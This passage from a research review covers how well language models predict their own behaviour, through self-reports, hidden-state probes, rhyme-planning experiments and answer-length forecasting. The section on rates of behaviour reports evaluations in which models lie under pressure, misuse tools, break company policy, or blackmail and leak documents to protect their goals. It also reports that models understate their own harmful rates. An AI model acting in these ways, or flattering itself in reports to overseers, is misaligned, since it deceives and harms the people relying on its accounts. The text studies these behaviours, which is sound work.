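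GPT-5.5 and Gemini underestimated the influence of a sentence in the prompt, but in another case Opus 4.7 overestimated it. The prompt contained a problem whose answer is 1 hour, followed by an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction and answered 1 in all five trials, but when asked which part of the prompt affected its answer most, it chose that instruction. The request for an answer in hours had the largest effect, since the model usually answered 60 without it.

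### Failures with reasoning allowed

A limit on what one forward pass can compute might explain some of the failures in Binder and colleagues' experiments, because those models had to reply without chain of thought. It cannot explain the failures in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, because all nine tasks ask the model to write down its reasoning before its forecast. Models with a separate thinking mode could also use it, with a budget of 4,096 tokens. In the example about weights, GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

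This is far more than a school maths problem requires. A model with that much room could solve both versions of the problem and report whether the results differ. It would no longer be forecasting in the strict sense, but it should get the right answer.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini worked through the problem and still predicted the wrong result. The benchmark's instructions tell models to think about their own tendencies and not about the correct answer, so a lack of guidance does not explain such errors either. A more likely cause is that a model reasons differently when it predicts what it would do than when it does the task.

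Turning on thinking mode raised the benchmark score for some model families and lowered it for others. This suggests that the models' failures were not simply due to a lack of steps for simulating their answers, because extra steps should then have helped more consistently.

### Training by reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues also tried to improve the forecasts with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. They built the training questions from about 100 public datasets and used each model's own sampled answers to determine the correct forecasts. A model received up to 1 point for an accurate forecast and half a point for a reply in the right format.

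After training, average skill rose in all three open models, from −0.007 to +0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from +0.108 to +0.120 for Qwen3-8B and from +0.080 to +0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B. Better accuracy accounted for 88% of the rise in the raw score for Qwen, 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS, and the rest came from more replies being readable. Before training, GPT-OSS often used up its token budget on reasoning and gave no answer.

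The remaining skill comes almost entirely from the two text tasks. On the other seven, each trained model's average skill is within 0.002 of zero, the score of a predictor that ignores the question. Llama rose to that level from −0.104. When predicting whether an edit flips the answer, all three trained models still score below zero (−0.003 for Llama, −0.089 for Qwen and −0.027 for GPT-OSS). Training on that task alone left Llama and Qwen below zero and reduced GPT-OSS from +0.082 to +0.013.

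Supervised fine-tuning, the method that Binder and colleagues used, did worse. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on written examples of one task, which was to estimate how likely an edit is to flip the answer. Average skill over the whole benchmark fell from −0.007 to −0.069 in Llama and from +0.108 to −0.019 in Qwen. On the other tasks, the trained Llama often produced gibberish. Binder and colleagues tested their models on new prompts but only on the properties used in training, so this problem did not arise in their main results.

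Models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models did. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each better than the other at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen's skill at predicting itself was 0.129, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen, and GPT-OSS's skill at predicting itself was 0.125, against 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the forecasting model's general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour it predicts.

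### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar asked a model to predict how often it behaves in a certain way across many prompts, rather than predict one answer. One of their tests measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user insists on a different one. They measured this rate for each exam subject, such as law or physics, and asked the model to estimate each rate.

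The researchers used nine such evaluations. Of the other eight, five cover demographic bias in decisions, accuracy on exam questions, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, misusing tools under pressure, and lying under pressure. Two use the same simulated airline conversations, where the model can break company policy or hand the customer to a human. The last places the model in scenarios where it might blackmail someone or leak documents to protect its goals. The researchers tested six small or mid-sized models, plus three leading models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

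The forecasts were scored by correlation, which is +1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A model that gives the same estimate for every subject also scores 0, because it does not distinguish between subjects.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.04 |
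| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, choosing which of two situations would have the higher rate | +0.22 |
| **From the model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| **From the exact test items** | |
| The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
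| **Without asking any model** | |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

When the models were given only a description, their statements about themselves had almost no predictive value. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24. Asking about the model itself still brought no benefit, since the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, a difference small enough to be chance.

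Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts from the exact items with the behaviour of every model in the study. A model's forecasts correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. Here too, the forecasts seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave, but very little about how they differ from one another. Opus 4.7's estimate about `max()` fits this pattern because it described how such code usually looks.

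Larger models did not forecast clearly better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, forecasts made from a description had a correlation only 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Reasoning left these forecasts largely unchanged. It improved forecasts made from the exact items for two of the three leading models, but it improved their forecasts about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

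Fine-tuning a model on its own record can teach it its measured rates, but it also changes the behaviour it is meant to predict, so the trained model's predictions partly describe its old behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, by contrast, forecasts about the effect of changing a prompt followed the new behaviour. According to Blandfort and Pawar, this is because a rate across many prompts has to be stored as a fact, and a stored fact does not update when the behaviour changes.

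### Flattering bias

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed their forecasts but did not make them more accurate. In the six of nine evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models working from a description estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. A tendency to guess low would not alone produce both effects.

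The bias was strongest in PropensityBench, the evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, where models working from a description understated their real rates by 42 points on average. Most denied that they would misuse the tools in any of the situations. These constant denials don't show which situations are riskier, and the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.00. When models were asked the same question about AI agents in general, the correlation was +0.26. When they were given the exact items, it was +0.06 for questions about themselves and +0.43 for questions about AI agents in general.

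The models therefore had some information about which situations lead to misuse, but their descriptions of themselves barely reflected it. Asking them to choose between two situations recovered part of it, with a correlation of +0.21, perhaps because a choice does not require them to report a particular rate of misuse. This failure is unrelated to answer length or the number of computing steps. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two framings after seeing the final results, so it describes these models and does not test a prediction made in advance.

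A forecast with this bias would mislead anyone who used it to judge whether a model is safe. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking how AI agents in general would behave, which removes much of the bias and is at least as accurate. They suggest measuring the behaviour of a similar model instead where possible.

### Forecasts from other models' behaviour

The most accurate forecasts in the study came from a simple average. To predict how often a model gives way to users on law questions, for example, the researchers averaged the rates at which the other models did so. Across all the evaluations, these forecasts had a correlation of +0.53 with the models' actual behaviour. Even a perfect forecaster could not reach +1, because the measured rates are noisy. In the median case, the forecasts reached 69% of the highest correlation the noise allowed, which corresponds to roughly half of the predictable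 variation.

The average is calculated without running the target model, so its accuracy must come from what the models have in common, such as similar training data and the relative difficulty of the questions. Physics questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the rest. Much of the variation in these rates could therefore be predicted without simulating the target model's steps. The same is probably true of the "Are you sure?" bias in Binder and colleagues' experiment, since GPT-4o could predict this bias in Llama at least as well as Llama could.

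The method requires someone to run the other models on the same test items, so it doesn't help where nobody has tested any model. It also predicts only rates. A user who knows that a model gives way on 30% of law questions still can't predict what it will do with the next one.

How well the average works depends on how similar the models are. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of predictable variation that is specific to one model as

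1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where the average of the other models reached a correlation of +0.83. It was about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, where the average reached +0.89.

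At the other extreme, the model-specific share was as high as about 0.97 in the airline conversations. Other models' behaviour did not help predict which requests would lead a model to break company policy (correlation −0.09). Self-knowledge would have helped most here, but the models' forecasts about themselves reached correlations of only +0.01 when they were given a description and +0.11 when they were given the exact items. This evidence is weak because each correlation rests on seven test conditions. The items also included only the opening of a conversation in which the model could take up to 40 steps, so the length of the interaction may partly explain the poor forecasts.

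## Is later content already settled inside the model before it writes?

A language model's hidden states may contain information about who the main character of its story will be, even if the model cannot report it. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) looked for this kind of information, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) cites that work as evidence that simple probes can partly predict tokens beyond the next one. Later studies moved from the next few tokens to properties of whole answers, and from reading hidden states to changing them.

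### What a probe can show

Dong and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on the model's hidden states. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They tried every layer of the model and eleven probe sizes, from 1 to 1,024 hidden units, and reported the best combination.

Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a powerful enough predictor could forecast any property of the answer from the prompt's text alone. A probe's success is therefore evidence about the model only if the probe is too weak to work out the property itself. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe that learns to solve the task makes the hidden state appear to contain more than it does. This is unlikely for Dong and colleagues' probes, which were small and stopped improving with size at roughly 8 to 32 units, depending on the property.

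Even a weak probe can pick up cues that any reader of the prompt would notice, so probes, like self-reports, need a baseline that predicts from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues compare their classification probes only with random guessing, so we can't tell how much the model's own processing adds.

Information about later output can also be present in the model without affecting what it writes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model writing the even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and up. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan them because each number follows from the one before.

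### Six properties of whole answers

Dong and colleagues chose properties that the first token should not reveal. For instance, they told models to explain their reasoning before naming an option in a multiple-choice question. They wanted to avoid cases such as a model answering yes or no in the language of the question, where a probe could rule out "yes" and "no" by detecting that the question is in French.

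| Property | What the model has to do | What the probe forecasts | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general question or instruction | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Character choice | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
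| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | The option, A to E | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a medical or science question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a position on it | Whether the position matches the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

Dong and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model had a base version, trained only to continue text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. For length and reasoning steps, they report the rank correlation between the forecasts and the actual values, which is 1 if the forecasts put all the answers in the right order. The table shows their results for Qwen2-7B when they tested the probe on new prompts from its training dataset and on prompts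 from the other dataset.

| Rank correlation | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tuned model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Length, base model | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps, tuned model | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps, base model | 0.84 | 0.66 |

In this model, only length becomes easier to read after tuning, although Dong and colleagues conclude that both properties do. They also take the transfer between datasets as a sign that the probes found general patterns, but some of what the length probe learned was evidently specific to one collection of prompts. When the probe is applied to the other dataset, the Pearson correlation for the tuned model's length falls from 0.85 to 0.57, so the share of the variation that the forecasts explain (the square of the correlation) drops from about 72% to 32%.

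The probes for the other four properties beat random guessing, both on the dataset they were trained on and on the other one. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and scored the probes by F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1. The probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B, in line with the original result, and about 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They scored below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

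The animal test is far easier than predicting the hero of a whole story, which the models in Binder and colleagues' experiment failed to do. The model writes only one sentence, so the animal appears within a few words. The test also keeps only the four most common animals, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. The prompt includes the opening of the story, where a pond or a farmyard makes some animals more likely than others.

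Probes could forecast the two properties that depend on the truth from almost any layer after the first few, with only about 8 units. Probes for length did best in the middle layers, and those for the animal and the chosen option in later ones. This raises a similar doubt, because a probe that can read correctness so early and with so few units may be detecting a feature of the question, such as its subject or obscurity.

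Within each of four model families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted output length and animal choice better in larger models. This pattern did not hold across families.

To get more examples, the researchers cut answers off at random points, several tokens before the key information, and recorded the hidden state there. The main scores appear to mix these states with those from the end of the prompt, so they don't only measure how well an answer can be forecast before any of it is written.

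In a separate test, Dong and colleagues used their probes to predict the animal and correctness from evenly spaced points in the answer, stopping before the word that reveals the animal. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview of its answer, then concentrates on the next few words, and that the outcome becomes clearer again as the text builds up.

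The model may still have the information when accuracy dips. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, pass information between token positions through attention. A later token can draw directly on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't need to copy a forecast into every new state.

### Asking the same models

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before writing it. The base models first saw a few examples with the correct lengths, but their estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths. Most tuned models did only slightly better, and the probes did far better than both. In the same comparison for the choice of animal, the base models' self-reports were about as accurate as chance or worse, and the tuned models' were only marginally better.

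The length comparison favored the probes over the self-reports. The researchers scored each estimate against an answer they had recorded earlier, without asking for an estimate. A model that estimated 100 tokens and then wrote 100 would therefore be marked wrong if its earlier answer had 300. Models also have little reason to learn how many tokens a text contains, although a rank correlation doesn't penalize a wrong scale as long as longer answers get higher estimates. Together with the probes' advantage in training examples, these problems make the gap weak evidence about what the models could learn to report.

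### Swapping the hidden states

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the hidden states at the end of a prompt determine which animal appears in the model's story. They paired prompts that had led to different animals. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other, and let the model continue the story. If these states settled the choice, the other story's animal should have appeared.

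It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The swap worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models. Llama-3-8B was the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also used.

The swap left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still use the original story when it reached the animal. The simplest explanation is that the story makes a certain animal likely and the final hidden state reflects this, but the model selects the animal later, from the story itself. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal are seldom specific to it. In one of their examples, the model introduces a "small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious.

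### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyme allows a clearer test, because the writer of a couplet has to end on a particular sound and needs words that lead up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced the rhyme, the researchers trained a second network to break down the model's activity into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept.

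At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because the line no longer compared his hunger to a rabbit. The researchers also inserted "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems to which the word was unrelated, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

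Hanna and Ameisen use this experiment to define planning by its effects. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. A successful probe alone is not enough to establish either kind of planning, but the rabbit couplet shows both.

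The evidence is nevertheless narrow. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that it consists of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot examine. The Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated.

### How common is planning?

Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They average a model's hidden states at the end of many lines with one rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and compute

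steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They then add this vector to the hidden state at a single token of the first line and let the model write the second. When they steered the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering.

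To test for backward planning, in which a planned word shapes the words before it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then had the models supply that word again. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made it more likely. When the team steered models from one answer to another, such as from "eye" to "heart", the models changed "an" to "a" before they reached the noun. The team concludes that this kind of planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

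That conclusion depends on where the steering takes place. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, which is part of the prompt. Giving "wing" the hidden state of a word that rhymes with "light" is much like replacing the word, so a model that doesn't plan ahead, and uses the first line to find a rhyme only when it needs one, would respond the same way. At the line break, where Claude's planned words were active, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

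Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the hidden states at one position from the second prompt into the first. They then counted how often the new line rhymed with the second prompt's word. The table gives the results for four of the models when Ma and Rui copied the hidden states at all layers at once.

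| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word | New rhyme after copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. Copying the state at the line break produced the new rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7% in each of the other 13 models, which rely on the rhyme word itself while they write. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

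Hanna and Ameisen observed how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters look back for a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, where it gets the sound it has to match. The rhyme therefore affects the second line only after the model has written most of it.

When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. The words in between also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report forward planning with little backward planning, although Maar and colleagues found both in models of the same family. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen,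 unlike Maar and colleagues, kept the steering on while the model supplied the last word. This strong push towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it.

Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found less evidence of planning in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. It improvised on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

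Planning one word ahead is easier to find. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B usually got such cases right, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely, which confirms that the noun influenced the article. In a similar test with numbers, the small models worked out the right answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so being able to produce the later word doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt the earlier one to it.

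In ordinary prose, the hidden states contain much less information about distant words. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the token a given distance ahead in general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes did far better on rhyme words, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The prose probes learned from only 1,000 texts, too few to recognise many rare words, so they could have missed some information. Still, the contrast suggests that a distant word can be read from the hidden states mainly when the prompt narrows the choice, as a rhyme does. A request for a detective story barely narrows the choice of the detective's name.

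### Why hidden states contain information about later tokens

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for lookahead, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will be useful for later ones. In breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the next token happens to be useful for later ones as well. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps the model with the next word and every word after it.

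Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. Let ℓⱼ be the model's prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the model's parameters as it uses them at position i. Training changes the parameters according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token. Those with j > i improve later predictions by changing what the model computes now, so they favor storing information in advance. Wu and colleagues removed these later terms in a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later predictions.

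An experiment on an artificial task showed that transformers can learn pre-caching when a task requires it. The model sometimes has to output the sum of a complicated function of each of the ten previous inputs. A small model can't compute this all at once, but it can do so easily if it has already computed and stored one value at each step. In one version of the task, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

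The difference between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on natural language. A small GPT-2 model had a cross-entropy error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a model that could not use any earlier token had an error of 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore lowered the error by 1.93 with myopic training, about 94% of the 2.05 reduction with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the lookahead in small models.

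In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size, so pre-caching may matter more in today's much larger models. But all the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so we can't conclude anything about preparation over hundreds of tokens.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation with evidence from Google's Gemma 2. Linear predictors trained to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one relied less on features that the model computes for later use than on features that directly help it predict the next token.

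How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models that generate strings from a formal grammar with models that solve path-finding problems. In the grammar task, the computation before the first output token was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding, it was also informative about much later tokens, which the paper interprets as capacity set aside for future output. But in path-finding the later steps also matter for the next token, because a first step is correct only if the rest of the route leads to the goal. In a story, the opening sentence can usually stay the same whatever name the hero is given later.

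## How accurately can the length of an answer be forecast?

Researchers can analyze forecasts of length more exactly than forecasts of other properties of a whole answer, such as its sentiment or the name of a character. Length can be counted, so nobody has to judge whether a forecast was right. Researchers can also have the model answer the same prompt many times to measure how much of the error is due to chance.

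Much of this research aims to make models cheaper to run. A server handles many requests at once without knowing how long each will take. According to *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), short requests therefore wait behind long ones, and many systems reserve memory for the longest possible answer but leave most of it unused. With forecasts, a server can run short requests first and spread the long ones over several machines. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a fully loaded system in *OUTLETS*, and the 99th-percentile delay for short requests fell by 34.8%.

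### Forecasts from the end of the prompt

Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using seven datasets. The models generated their answers at temperature 0.7. The probe predicted the number of tokens in the answer from the hidden states at the last prompt token, and the baseline was the dataset's median answer length. The table gives the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B in tokens, then the probe's error divided by the baseline's for all three models.

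| Dataset | Constant guess, Llama | Probe, Llama | Ratio, Llama | Ratio, Olmo-3-7B | Ratio, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
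| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | not tested |

In the countdown task, the model writes the numbers from n down to 0, where n is at most 300, so the prompt fixes the length. Llama's probe was off by 5.27 tokens on average, compared with 150.18 for the constant guess. Counting up produces the same numbers in the opposite order, yet the probe's error was almost six times as large. The most likely reason is that a countdown starts with n. At the end of the prompt, the hidden state has to represent n because n is the next token, and n also determines the length. When the model counts up, the next token is 0, and it doesn't need n until much later. If so, this is an example of what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

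On the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. These results exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, because their full length is unknown. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of the answers on GSM8K but 31% of the test answers on OpenThoughts-1k, so the figures for long reasoning don't cover the longest answers.

### Chance, the prompt and the hidden state

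A ratio of 0.72 could mean that the probe is poor or that there is little left to predict. To find out which, one needs the noise floor. Wang and colleagues show that the best possible forecaster guesses the median length of the answers the model might give to the prompt. Let L be the length of a sampled answer and R(a) the average error of always guessing a. Raising the guess by one token adds one token of error if L is at most a and removes one if L is greater:

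R(a + 1) − R(a) = P(L ≤ a) − P(L > a) = 2 · P(L ≤ a) − 1

Raising the guess lowers the average absolute error as long as fewer than half of the answers are at or below the guessed length, so the error keeps falling until the guess reaches the median.

For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues estimated the floor from ten answers per prompt, comparing each answer's length with the median length of the other nine. Their input-only baseline is a linear formula based on surface features of the prompt.

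| Forecast | Average error in tokens | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 | 0% |
| Surface features of the prompt | 50.5 | 34% |
| Probe on the hidden states | 42.3 | 69% |
| Spread between repeated samples | 34.8 | 100% |

The gap between the constant guess's error and the spread is 58.7 − 34.8 = 23.9 tokens. The probe removes 58.7 − 42.3 = 16.4 tokens of that gap, or 69%. The surface features remove 8.2 tokens, half as much as the probe.

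The spread of 34.8 tokens due to chance makes up 59% of the constant guess's error, and no forecaster that sees only the prompt can remove it. Of the remaining error, a forecaster can remove 8.2 tokens using only the prompt's word count and which words occur in it.

The hidden states reduce the probe's error by another 8.2 tokens. But the model computes them from the prompt, so a separate predictor that does more than count words might get the same information, for example by estimating how many steps a maths problem needs. Wang and colleagues compared a predictor based on DistilBERT, a small separate language model that reads only the prompt, with one that used the answering model's last hidden state. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, their errors were 24.4 and 24.5 tokens respectively. Averaged over maths, coding, long documents and chat, the hidden-state predictor had the lower error (49.1 against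 64.5 tokens), so the hidden state does usually contain information that DistilBERT did not extract from the prompt.

The remaining 7.5 tokens are the gap between the probe's error and the spread of sampled lengths. Some of this gap probably comes from training on a single sampled length per prompt, which is a noisy example of the typical length. When Wang and colleagues trained a predictor for Qwen-2.5-7B on the median length of 16 samples instead of the length of one, its average error fell from about 66 to 61 tokens, with both errors measured against the same medians.

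The noise floor of 34.8 is slightly too high because the median of nine answers only estimates the true median. Comparing each answer with the median of all ten gives 30.0, which is slightly too low because each answer helps set the median it is compared with. With a floor of 30.0, the probe closes 57% of the gap.

### The noise floor for longer answers

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, measured the floor more precisely, with 200 answers to each of 300 chat prompts from Qwen3-32B. The lengths for a given prompt roughly followed a normal distribution, for which the smallest possible average error is

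σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the lengths. Averaged over the prompts, this floor was 129.5 tokens. The best predictor, a small neural network that reads the hidden states of all layers, had an error of 168.1, and none of the more elaborate designs did better. Even a perfect forecaster would come within 100 tokens of the actual length only about 58% of the time. The best of these predictors managed 49%.

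The floor on forecast error rises with the length of the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of answer length is roughly 0.149 times the mean length plus 27 tokens. The floor is about 46 tokens (23%) for a prompt whose answers average 200 tokens and about 140 tokens (14%) for one whose answers average 1,000, so longer answers are harder to forecast in tokens but easier as a percentage. An error of 100 tokens is hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers usually are.

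The standard deviation of these lengths is typically 15% of the mean. If the model had the same chance of stopping at every token, the standard deviation would be about as large as the mean, and the unavoidable error would be about 74% of the mean length. For one prompt with an average answer of 1,946 tokens, Shi and colleagues found that the probability of stopping rose from almost 0 to almost 1 over about 350 tokens. They attribute the remaining spread mainly to differences in the number of segments, such as sentences, list items or reasoning steps.

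Wang and colleagues emphasize occasional very long answers more than Shi and colleagues do. For each of six example prompts, Wang and colleagues' longest sampled answer was two to four times the median length. Shi and colleagues found only a slight skew towards long answers in most prompts, with one clear case of runaway text. Their evidence about the typical distribution of lengths is stronger because they drew 200 samples per prompt rather than 16. A server that reserves memory for answers still has to allow for rare cases of runaway text.

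### Updating the forecast while the model writes

A forecast can improve once the answer has begun, because each sampled token settles a choice that was open at the end of the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues trained a second linear probe to estimate the number of remaining tokens at every position. They compared it with simply subtracting the tokens generated so far from the first forecast, so that a forecast of 200 tokens becomes about 150 after 50 tokens.

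On GSM8K with Llama, the average error over all positions was 70.2 tokens for a constant guess, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the running probe. The running probe clearly beat the countdown in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in five. When Merzouk and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on shuffled targets, its error was close to that of the constant guess, so the running probe's accuracy doesn't come from its flexibility.

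Running probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on another dataset in 29 of 44 cases. Running probes trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both on other counting tasks. A probe trained on counting can succeed by detecting n, which doesn't help it predict the length of an answer to a maths problem.

The probe's running estimate of the remaining length sometimes rises during an answer. Qwen3-4B wrote the word "Wait" 55 times in its GSM8K answers, typically to take back something it had just written. At that word, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. It rose in 95% of the cases. In one answer it jumped from 71 to 277, which was closer to the true remainder of about 800 but still far too low.

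The jump may show that the hidden state reflects the extra work ahead. But Merzouk and colleagues point out that they matched the comparison positions by their place in the answer and by the probe's accuracy, not by word. In the training data, "Wait" tends to be followed by a lot of text, so the probe may have learned to raise its forecast whenever the word appears. Checking whether the jump is larger when more text actually follows could separate the two explanations. The evidence also comes from one model, one dataset and one word, and all 55 cases occurred in the half of the answers where the probe was least accurate. Llama never wrote "Wait" in its 1,313 answers, so it could not provide a second test.

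On average, uncertainty about the remaining length can only shrink as the answer grows. Shi and colleagues state this without limiting it to the average, but it isn't true for every answer. If a model unexpectedly starts to correct itself, the range of plausible lengths can widen.

### Changing the length on purpose

Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the direction defined by the probe's weights affects what the model writes. They added a multiple of it to Llama's hidden state at layer 24, at every position, while Llama solved GSM8K problems. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering. Across a range of moderate steering strengths, the average rose steadily from 155 to 283 tokens. The strongest steering they tried at each extreme gave averages of 111 and 741 tokens, and 58% of the answers in the 741-token case hit the token limit.

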